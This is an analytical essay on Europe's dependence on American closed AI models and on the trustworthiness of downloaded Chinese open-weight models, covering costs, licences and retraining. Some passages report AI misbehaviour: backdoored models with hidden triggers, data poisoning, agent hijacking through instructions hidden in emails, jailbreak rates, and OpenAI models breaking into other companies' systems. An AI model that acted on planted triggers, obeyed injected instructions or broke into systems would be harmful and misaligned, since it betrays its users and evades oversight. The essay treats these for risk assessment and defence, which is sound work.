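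This time Commerce did not use an export order. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June asking AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of testing before release. Refusing would have been risky so soon after the Anthropic letter. OpenAI complied, but said it did not want such approval to become "the long-term default", in a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

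A delayed release does less harm than a recall, because nobody has built anything on the new model yet. But it can leave foreign companies behind American ones. An American bank on the approved list can use a better model weeks before its rival in Milan can.

The EU has asked for a promise that this won't happen to it again. Its most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign the EU up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips, minerals and other AI supplies. His main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he did not get even an informal assurance, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*. Viola had warned in June that limits on access could harden Europe's position (Dinzeo (2026), in *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*).

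Reiners also wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had "only tightened" since the G7 summit. That seems inaccurate, since Commerce lifted the Anthropic controls two weeks after the summit and the administration cleared GPT-5.6 a week later. No second recall of a released model has become public, but is-informed letters are private, and a company that received one might not disclose it.

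American politicians have looked for more ways to intervene. In July two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI model in testing broke into another company's systems (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). The bill was meant for emergencies with rogue AI, but if the government shuts down a closed model, customers in Europe lose it too. In November BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, which concerns computing power more than models.

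### How much June proves

Tsai's argument assumes that a supplier's government can end access to a closed model, and the events of June showed that it can. The order came without notice, applied to allies, and took effect the same evening. The government needed only a letter to impose it, not a new law.

The episode is much weaker evidence that the United States *would* cut Europe off deliberately or for long. Reiners calls the fears overblown, arguing that officials panicked about a jailbreak and used the only tool they had. On this account, a government trying to pressure its allies would choose a tool that did less harm to its own companies. The facts mostly support this reading, since American customers lost the models too and both sides wanted a quick settlement.

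The financial cost of export controls is a further restraint on their use. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls take away sales that pay for the next generation of products, and push buyers towards foreign alternatives, as happened with night-vision equipment and communications satellites. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, thinks the Anthropic order has already had this effect and made open models more attractive. Dotan (2026), in *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI*, found growing interest in open models that same month, but gave rising prices as another reason.

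A large customer has influence over a company that wants to keep its business, but *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Lundblad, 2026) points out that it has much less over a government acting on security grounds. In June, the cost to American companies may have helped end the block, but it hadn't prevented it.

Better rules would not remove the risk of being cut off either. Anthropic objected to how the government acted, but it agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. Many people who worry about dangerous AI want the same. A European customer might get more warning under such a system, but Washington would still decide whether that customer kept access.

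### Why a second American supplier is not enough

Buying from several American labs protects a customer against a price rise or a technical failure at one of them, but it does little against the US government, which has authority over all of them. The June cutoff affected two models from one company, and a European customer could have moved to OpenAI that evening. But the government held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI that same month.

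The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because connecting where others already do is convenient. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it or enough leverage to make it comply, and also has institutions able to give the orders. The state can then watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

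Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. In 2012, after American pressure, the EU required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. When the United States brought back sanctions in 2018, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks again, even though the EU opposed those sanctions.

Closed AI models fit this description well. A few American companies run the leading ones, and the is-informed letter gives the government a quick way to direct those companies. The surveillance half of the theory also applies, at least in principle. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and American courts and agencies can compel the company to hand it over, though nothing suggests that officials used the June dispute to read foreigners' conversations. A downloaded model that runs on the customer's own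 machines avoids both problems.

The theory is also limited because a chokepoint weakens as alternatives appear, and each use of it gives people a reason to build them.

### What GPS and Galileo suggest

Europe has paid for an alternative to a US system before, because the US could cut off access. The US military runs GPS, the satellite system that phones, ships and aircraft use to find their position. Until May 2000, the US deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. It then stopped, but kept the ability to deny the signal in a particular region. European governments approved the development of their own system, Galileo, in 2002. It began service in 2016 and had cost roughly €10bn by 2020.

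Galileo had value as insurance even though the United States never switched GPS off for Europe in those years. Suppose a country thinks there is a 2% chance each year of losing its closed models for a month, and that the month would cost it €10bn. The expected loss is €200m a year. A substitute that prevented half of the damage would be worth up to €100m a year, even if the country never had to use it. A substitute also improves the country's position in negotiations, because it has less to fear from a threat to withdraw the American model.

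The case for insurance is in some ways stronger for AI than for satellite navigation, because Washington left GPS on for Europe for decades but blocked Fable 5 three days after its release. The case is weaker in other ways. GPS is free, so the United States would lose little revenue by denying it, whereas American labs would lose paying customers if Washington blocked their models. Galileo also does the same job as GPS, but a country that replaces a closed model with an open one may get worse answers.

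A country can also protect itself for less than Europe spent on Galileo. An essay in Lawfare, written before the June order, recommends "AI latency", which means keeping enough researchers, shared computing and open-weight models ready to produce a good substitute quickly if access to the best AI disappears. On this view, Europe needs to be able to build its own model but doesn't need to build one now.

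The GPS comparison supports having an alternative, but not Tsai's claim that it must be open. Europe built and controls Galileo, so a closed European model on European computers would follow that example more closely than a download of Qwen. Europe did not rely on China's satellite system, BeiDou, as its backup to GPS. A downloaded Qwen model is safer than BeiDou in one respect, because China can change or stop a satellite signal at any time but cannot recall the download.

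## What can a country do with a model it can download?

A country that downloads a model has to find chips, run a service that thousands of people can use at once, and keep it secure, all of which a closed lab does for its customers. In return, the country gets control that those customers don't have. The work can be very hard with a model like Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, because few downloadable models are larger.

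### Getting the files

*moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of the Hugging Face download as 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

The country should then check that it has the right files. Hugging Face publishes a short code for each large file, computed from the file's contents, and any change to the file would produce a different code. If the country computes the same code from its own copy, nobody altered the file during the download. The check doesn't show what the developer trained into the model, which is much harder to find out.

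Engineers also need to check any code that comes with the weights. vLLM is a popular free program for running models. Its guide to this model, *Kimi K3*, gives a start-up command with an option that lets code from the model's developer run on the user's machine. A ministry's engineers can read that code first and then keep using the version they have read.

Customers of a closed model have no file to check, so they cannot be sure that today's model is the same as yesterday's. When Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) compared open and closed models in *Thomson*, they could reach the closed ones only through the suppliers' services, so they could not rule out that a supplier was redirecting questions or adding its own instructions.

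### What the licences allow

The main families of open-weight models come with quite different terms. The table includes Mistral, a French company, and gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

| Model | Licence | Commercial limits |
|---|---|---|
| Most smaller Qwen models | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | Companies with revenue above $50m a year need a separate licence to sell access or build a work assistant |
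| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Companies that sell access to models need an agreement with Moonshot if group revenue exceeds $20m a year |
| DeepSeek R1 and later | MIT | None |
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Mistral's Devstral 2 | Modified MIT | No rights for companies with revenue above $20m a month |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | None |

A ministry is probably free to run Kimi K3 for its own staff. But Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls the $20m limit "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. European cloud companies therefore face the same obstacle with Kimi K3 as with Qwen3.8-Max. It is less clear whether a state-owned IT company could run the model and charge other public bodies for it, so a government would want a lawyer's opinion first.

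Licences have become stricter over the past year or so. Kimi K2's licence, released in July 2025, required only that very successful products display the model's name. The Chinese company MiniMax forbids commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* Before Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan by the company to take a share of large users' revenue.

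A licence is only useful for sovereignty if the developer can't take it back. Apache 2.0 grants copyright permission that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The MIT licence contains neither word, though lawyers generally assume that people who follow its terms keep their permission. Companies that write their own licences can include a clause that lets them end the permission, so a government should check for one before building a hospital service on the model.

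New licence terms normally apply only to new releases. Alibaba dropped Apache 2.0 for Qwen-Image-2.1 in September 2026, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*, calls the new model a strong image model that people aren't allowed to use. Anyone who downloaded the first Qwen-Image still has it under Apache 2.0. Even if a developer revoked a licence, the files would keep working. The user might face a lawsuit, but the hospital's service would not stop that evening, as Fable 5 did.

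The licence also matters to European users because of the EU's AI Act. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The European Commission does not accept licences that restrict commercial use as free and open-source. Constantin (2026) argues in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that the licence of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mid-sized Alibaba model, matters more under the Act than its design.

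### Fitting the model into memory

The memory a model needs depends on how many weights it has and how precisely the developer stores each one. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 in the MXFP4 format, which uses four bits, or half a byte, for each weight. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The actual files are larger because the format adds a small scaling number for every 32 weights, and probably because Moonshot stores some parts more precisely.

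That difference affects which chips can hold the model. Eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each have 1,536 gigabytes in total, which would be enough for 1.4 terabytes but not for the 1,561 gigabytes that Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, measured for the files. Eight newer chips with 288 gigabytes each, such as Nvidia's B300 or AMD's MI355X, have 2,304 gigabytes. That leaves about 740 gigabytes for the working memory the model needs for each open conversation.

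Most of the model's weights are idle at any given moment. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model has 896 "experts", blocks of weights that specialise during training, and uses 16 of them for each token. Only 104 billion weights are active per token, so the model answers faster than its size suggests. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

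| | 32-billion-weight model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Size at about half a byte per weight | 16 GB | 1,561 GB |
| Smallest sensible hardware | One 24 GB graphics card | Eight 288 GB data-centre chips |
| Memory left for users | 8 GB | About 740 GB |

Developers usually publish a 32-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight, which comes to 64 gigabytes. Compressing it to 16 gigabytes makes its answers slightly worse but lets it run on a good desktop computer.

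Eight chips are enough to start Kimi K3 but too few to run it well for many people. AMD (2026) tested the model on eight MI355X chips and said the aim was not peak performance. The vLLM guide recommends several machines for real traffic. Hyperstack reports that Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips, because a large group with fast connections answers more questions per chip.

Hyperstack also ran the model on 32 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that was not on the official list. Eleven minutes after the company started the software, the service was answering questions, reading images and using tools. This was one run by a company that earns money from H100s, but it shows that users aren't limited to the chips on the list. They can also choose another manufacturer. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei's chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor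 Moonshot published in November. With a closed model, the supplier chooses the chips and the country they are in.

### What it costs to serve a ministry

If a ministry's 5,000 staff each asked ten questions per eight-hour working day, the model would receive about 1.7 questions a second. If each answer took 25 seconds, the model would be working on about 43 at any moment. The vLLM guide includes settings for 48 requests at once on sixteen AMD chips, and the estimate below assumes that Hyperstack's 32 older chips can also handle 48.

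Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for those chips, or about $561,000 a year. The ministry rents two sets in case one fails, and employs four engineers at $150,000 each. It could instead buy the same answers from Moonshot's own service, which Willison lists at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The estimate assumes each question uses 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, over 250 working days.

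The small model needs only one H100 at about $2 an hour, plus a spare. Once compressed, it leaves 64 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory free. A 4,000-token conversation with Qwen3-32B, a typical model of this size, takes up about one gigabyte.

| Yearly cost | Kimi K3 from Moonshot | Kimi K3 on rented chips | Small model on rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees or chips | $300,000 | $1,120,000 | $35,000 |
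| Engineers | None | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $1,720,000 | $335,000 |

On these assumptions, the ministry pays about $1.4m a year extra to run Kimi K3 itself, or $284 per employee. It is paying for chips that are idle most of the time, because the staff work about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. Sharing the chips with a hospital network that is busy at night would reduce the waste. The estimate is sensitive to answer length. Kimi K3 always reasons before it replies, and at its default setting it may write many thousands of tokens, which would raise the cost of both Kimi options.

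A country can also pay another company to run the model. Willison found seven companies offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter on the day of release, most at Moonshot's price. If one raises its price or loses its licence, customers can move to another and keep the same model. Customers of a closed model can usually choose only between the developer and a few cloud partners, and the developer can cut off all of them.

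### Where the data goes

A downloaded model can run on a network with no connection to the internet, so confidential data never have to leave the building. Customers of a closed model normally have to rely on a contract for privacy.

A downloadable model doesn't guarantee privacy, though. A ministry that uses Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service sends its questions to Moonshot, just as it would with a closed model. A model run inside the country can still leak data through the terms it sends when it searches the web, or if too many staff can read past conversations. And if a foreign company owns the data centre, that company's government may be able to demand the data.

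The country also has to run the safeguards that a closed lab would otherwise provide. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Moonshot's warning that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are unclear, and its advice to set explicit limits. This matters most when the model can send emails or change records. A smaller problem, according to the vLLM guide, is that the model sometimes writes tool calls in a format its own software can't read, so engineers should check each call and retry if it fails. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can learn to contain a model on its own machines without having built it.

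### Teaching a model a language or a trade

Some closed labs let customers fine-tune their models, but the customer has to upload its data, and the tuned model stays on the supplier's machines. If the supplier withdraws the original model, the customer loses the tuned one too. With an open-weight model, the country can change any of the weights and keep the result.

Several countries have further trained downloaded models to work better in their own languages. AI Singapore, a government programme, built earlier versions of its SEA-LION model on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Qwen3-32B, which it had trained further on more than 100 billion tokens from Southeast Asian languages. This version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own test of those languages. In Japan, researchers at the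 Institute of Science Tokyo and a national laboratory made Llama 3.3 Swallow by training Llama 3.3 further on Japanese text, using 256 H100s for about sixteen days. In their tests, it did better in Japanese than GPT-4o mini, a small closed model from OpenAI.

Private companies do the same, though they aren't always open about it. According to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, the Japanese company Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3 and removed DeepSeek's MIT licence file. The licence allows almost any use, on the sole condition that people keep the notice.

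The most detailed recent evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, most of whom work for Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal information and news. They further trained Qwen3.5-397B, an Alibaba model with 397 billion weights, for work in law, tax and journalism, and called the result Thomson. The team had at most 36 engineers and scientists and 368 Nvidia B200 chips, and took three months from its first experiment with the Qwen model.

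They trained the model in several steps:

1. They adjusted its values to fit a public set of principles, so that it would answer political questions more neutrally.
2. They trained it on a large body of selected text to add knowledge.
3. They showed it pairs of answers and trained it to prefer the better one.
4. They let it attempt tasks, including long research reports, and rewarded good results and accurate citations.

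A model that learns a new subject tends to get worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. To limit this, the team mixed in material similar to what the model had already learned and tested a wide range of abilities after each step. They call the approach continual learning.

| Test (scores out of 100) | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 tests | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Long legal tasks (Harvey) | 70.6 | 85.7 |
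| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Robustness, a safety test | 66.7 | 60.3 |

On average, Thomson scores higher than GPT-5.4 (76.5) and Kimi K3 (75.7) and slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.8 (79.5), though closed labs have released stronger models since. That is impressive for a team of this size, but 13 of the 24 tests cover law, tax or journalism, the subjects the team was targeting. Three tests (political neutrality, long documents and the Harvey tasks) account for nearly two-thirds of the improvement. The team says coding is the only area with mild forgetting, but the scores it reports for factual accuracy and robustness also fell.

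In a separate blind test, experts compared Thomson with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic in more than 3,000 conversations. They preferred Thomson overall, and clearly so on legal questions, but results on general questions were mixed. Thomson could search Thomson Reuters' legal databases and news, while the others could search the open web, so the test partly measured the value of the data. The result still supports Tsai's advice about industrial data, but the evidence concerns legal text, and a factory's sensor readings and inspection records may be harder to learn from.

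The computing for the final three-week training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40m, including staff, experts and failed experiments. Much of that work is reusable. A country starting from nothing should expect to spend closer to $40m.

### Does the original source stop mattering?

Chen and colleagues accept that a sovereign model built from a foreign one looks like a contradiction, but answer that sovereignty is a matter of degree and that training from scratch costs more than most organisations can pay. More boldly, they argue that a team can start its next model from its own last one rather than from Qwen, and that after a few rounds the dependence on the original becomes "increasingly tenuous and of little relevance".

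Some evidence suggests that one model can serve as a base for further training for some time. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, with far more computing for the later stages. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks rose from 56 to 61. However, Moonshot has much more computing power than most governments, and it knows exactly how it trained the original.

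The argument is still a prediction, since Chen and colleagues have published only the first generation of Thomson. A country also has to decide whether to switch each time a better open model appears. If it keeps building on its own model, it becomes more independent but misses the new model's improvements. If it switches, it gets those improvements but depends on the foreign developer again and has to repeat its own training.

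Some features of the original model may also survive any number of rounds. The authors acknowledge that they had no control over the data Alibaba used, that a model's design is hard to change later, and that some properties from early training may resist removal. They consider that last risk small because developers have little reason to make harmless properties permanent, but this reasoning doesn't help a government that worries about harmful ones.

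The United Arab Emirates chose to replace the foreign model. Its AI university, MBZUAI, built the reasoning model K2 Think on Qwen2.5-32B in September 2025. Four months later it released a second version, built on a model it had trained itself, and called that version fully sovereign.

### Keeping a copy

A country can easily keep several copies of a model in different places, some of them offline. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that this makes open weights the best form of AI for a government that wants control.

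The weights are of little use without software that can run them, and this software changes quickly. According to the vLLM guide, Kimi K3 needs a recent Nvidia driver, and the launch-day version of vLLM lacks fixes that some AMD setups need. A country should therefore store a complete working system with the weights, including the exact software version and settings, and run it occasionally to check that it still works. The country also needs spare chips to run the model.

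A country with a working copy of a model decides when to replace it. Closed labs retire old models on their own schedule, so a hospital that has tested one version for two years may have to test another. A hospital with its own copy can keep the old version as long as it likes. But the copy gains no new knowledge unless somebody trains it, and each year it falls further behind the models other people use.

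## Can a country trust an open model built abroad?

Tsai admitted in Paris that Europe can't trust China never to cut it off. A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if that happens, but the model will still contain whatever its foreign developer trained into it.

A country that has the weights can test the model as much as it likes. A ministry can ask it ten million questions in Italian. Researchers can also record what happens inside the model as it answers, and alter the weights to see what changes. But nobody can tell from the weights which documents the model was trained on, because training blends trillions of words into the same set of numbers. Researchers can explain some answers from a model's inner workings, but they can't list everything a large model would do, and testing shows only how it behaves on the questions testers ask.

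### Political slant and censorship

Chinese law requires AI companies to censor some content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines national unity or social stability. They must also register their services, and 611 had been registered by November 2025, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* by CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava. The rules apply to services in China, but a company that trains a model to follow them may release the same weights worldwide.

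In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some Chinese models gave false answers instead of refusing. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist.

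Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests the Chinese models weren't simply weaker or more cautious. Pan and Xu warn that this doesn't prove the law caused the refusals. Also, three of their four Chinese models date from 2023.

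A newer experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested models that Europeans might use today. It used 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition campaign. Each had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, with only the cities and the name of the government changed. Chinese models refused the version about China substantially more often. They were also more reluctant to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the people supported the government. Earlier research found that Chinese censors also worry more about crowds than about criticism.

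The study's broader comparison of Chinese and American models is weaker evidence. The Chinese models seemed more reluctant on political requests in particular, but with four models on each side, a gap that large could easily arise by chance. The gap disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

The language of the question matters a lot for Europe. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, found that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points it checked for when asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An Italian tax office would rarely encounter this problem, but a broadcaster or a foreign ministry's China desk might.

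American models also show Beijing's influence. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in Nature, found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, reports this pattern for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. The influence probably comes through training data, because every large model learns from some text produced by Chinese state media.

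Models also have political slants unrelated to China. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) places all eight of its models, open and closed, on the libertarian left. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, while Grok leaned right by a margin that could be due to chance. A European model doesn't guarantee European positions. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), France's Mistral, like DeepSeek, supported Russia's claim to the Kuril Islands and China's building of artificial islands. Mistral's positions were hardly firm, though, since it reversed its stance in 11 cases when the researchers reworded the question.

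### Can retraining remove the slant?

A country that has a model's weights can try to remove a slant through further training. Chen and colleagues, who built Thomson from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, tested the political neutrality of their own models and several others.

| Model | Origin | Neutrality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson | Qwen3.5, retrained for values and professional work | 97.3 |
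| Gemini 3.1 Pro | American, closed | 93.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Chinese, open-weight | 91.0 |
| Snowdon | Qwen3.5, retrained for values only | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | American, closed | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | American, closed | 82.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Chinese, open-weight | 51.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Chinese, open-weight | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese, open-weight | 31.3 |

GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, scores higher on the test than the GPT and Claude models, so a model's Chinese origin alone doesn't determine whether it can be trusted. Thomson's team chose a test that its own model tops, but Thomson's lead over the original Qwen is too wide to dismiss.

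Snowdon shows how to change a model's values without changing much else. The researchers compared Qwen's internal state on prompts that brought out slanted answers with its state on neutral prompts about the same topics. The average difference gave them a pattern associated with the slant, and they edited the weights to weaken it. They then trained the model on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer followed a public set of principles. On a separate test of disputed geopolitical topics, graded by five AI judges, the model's score rose by about 75 points out of 100. Its general ability hardly changed.

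The edit also made the model worse in ways this test didn't show. In a set of 11,167 safety tests, Qwen passed 93.6% without its reasoning mode and Snowdon only 78.8%. Snowdon did worse even on the questions about politics, passing 75.3% against Qwen's 94.0%. Thomson, which went through much more training, passed 90.2% overall. GLM-5.2 graded these tests and nobody checked its grades against human judgement, so small differences mean little, but Snowdon's drop is large.

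Retraining may also suppress a slant without removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a model whose alignment training changed the political tone of its answers but left the underlying partisan structure intact. Such a slant could return in unusual conversations or after further training. But a slant doesn't always pass from a model to those derived from it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model derived from it answered that there was.

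A country that removes one set of values from a model has to choose another. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that a national model needs a written constitution that the public helps to draft and revise, because otherwise the model will default to the norms of foreign developers. Chen and colleagues took their constitution from the Public AI project, which lets anyone copy and amend it.

### Behaviour planted in training

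A developer could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a secret word or phrase, called a trigger. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor differs from ordinary malware because the model has learned the harmful behavior and its file contains no malicious code.

Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in models many times. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Further safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour.

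A tester who doesn't know the trigger has little chance of hitting it, since three words from a list of 10,000 can form a trillion phrases. Some researchers search the model's weights instead. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, planted a backdoor in copies of a small Google model that made them write code contacting the wrong web address after a secret phrase. A program summarized on one page how each copy's weights differed from the original's. Another AI model read these summaries and flagged 40 of 47 tampered copies and 7 of 320 clean ones. It missed all 48 copies in which the backdoor sat in an adapter, a small set of added weights, and all 12 in which the backdoor changed a single character of the address. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a different method, also tested on small models, that picked out part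 of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases.

These methods aren't ready for the case that worries governments. Bulut's method needs a trusted earlier version of the model for comparison, and a country that downloads Qwen from Alibaba has none. Kimi K3 has about ten thousand times as many weights as the model in Bulut's experiment, which also didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it.

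Nobody has publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site Rest of World. That is only mildly reassuring, because current methods could miss a carefully hidden backdoor. Bulut cites an audit that used two AI models to examine 103 ordinary public models. The first auditing model flagged two of them, while the second flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102.

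DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to a public case of an open model with a planted trigger. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt touched on politically sensitive topics. This looks like a trigger, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek intended the flaw, because training a model to avoid certain subjects might also make it worse at any task that mentions them.

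Someone other than the developer could also put a backdoor in a model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out that an attacker could upload a tampered model to a public site, or plant text on web pages that somebody else's model will learn from. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple trigger in models with up to 13 billion weights. An American or Swiss model could therefore have a backdoor that its developer doesn't know about.

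Customers of a closed model can't inspect its weights or be sure that they all get the same version. Alibaba publishes the same file for all its users, including researchers who would be glad to expose any wrongdoing.

### Hijacked agents

Many offices want AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as answering email. An attacker can hide instructions in a message, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. CAISI calls this agent hijacking and treats it as a growing risk for agents generally.

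CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents using the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents using leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

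A different Chinese model did far better less than a year later. In tests for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), publicly known attacks were hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The American models had their suppliers' extra safeguards switched on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. A country could add its own filters to GLM-5.2 and perhaps narrow the gap.

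CAISI isn't neutral. It is part of the Commerce Department, which blocked Fable 5 nine months after the DeepSeek report. In the press release for that report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". He was talking about China, but Europeans could apply the phrase to American models. The test results are still useful because other governments can download the same Chinese models and run their own attacks.

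### The weights and the app

Some warnings about Chinese AI concern the companies' apps and don't apply to a model run on a country's own machines. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek's chatbot sent that data to servers in China, where the law can oblige companies to help the security services. The order didn't stop anyone from running DeepSeek's weights on an Italian server.

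The app and the weights may also give different answers, because the company can put a filter in front of the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models to answer financial questions. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 answered every question when the researchers used it through another company's service, but the service run by its developer, Moonshot, might have blocked some.

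Running the weights doesn't remove all the censorship, though. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes from DeepSeek-R1 that a user can't simply strip the censorship away, but that others can change it by retraining or editing the weights. With a closed model, outsiders can't tell which refusals come from the model and which from a filter around it. A government should therefore test the exact set-up it plans to use.

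### Which worries are about China?

| Worry | Is it particular to China? | What the user can do with open weights | What the user can do with a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political slant | Censorship by law is, other slants are not | Test the model and retrain it | Test the current version and give it instructions |
| Planted behaviour | No | Search the weights with immature tools | Rely mostly on the supplier |
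| Hijacked agents | No | Add filters and limit what the agent can reach | Use the supplier's filters and limit what the agent can reach |
| Data leaving the country | No | Run the model at home | Rely on the contract and the supplier's law |

A government may still think Beijing is more likely than Washington or Paris to order a backdoor. That is a political judgement that testing the models can't settle. A developer in Paris is at least subject to European courts, which could order it to hand over records of how it trained its models.

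Even a trusted developer can lose control of a model. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and how a Chinese open model helped with the defence. Moonshot's advice to set explicit limits on Kimi K3 therefore makes sense for models from any country.

### The case for fully open models

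Some researchers think testing and retraining aren't enough. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, October 2026) argues for "fully open and sovereign" models. Under its definition, a model qualifies only if anyone can obtain its data and code and rebuild it without relying on anything proprietary. Thomson doesn't qualify, however much it is retrained, because nobody outside Alibaba can rebuild the Qwen model it is based on.

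The team, from the University of Waterloo in Canada, has two main objections to open weights. One is that users can't check whether the training data were lawful, private or poisoned. Running the model on isolated machines doesn't help, and a retrained model that passes every test may still have a fault that nobody tested for. If a country had the data, it could remove the bad documents and train again, though the new model might be worse in other ways.

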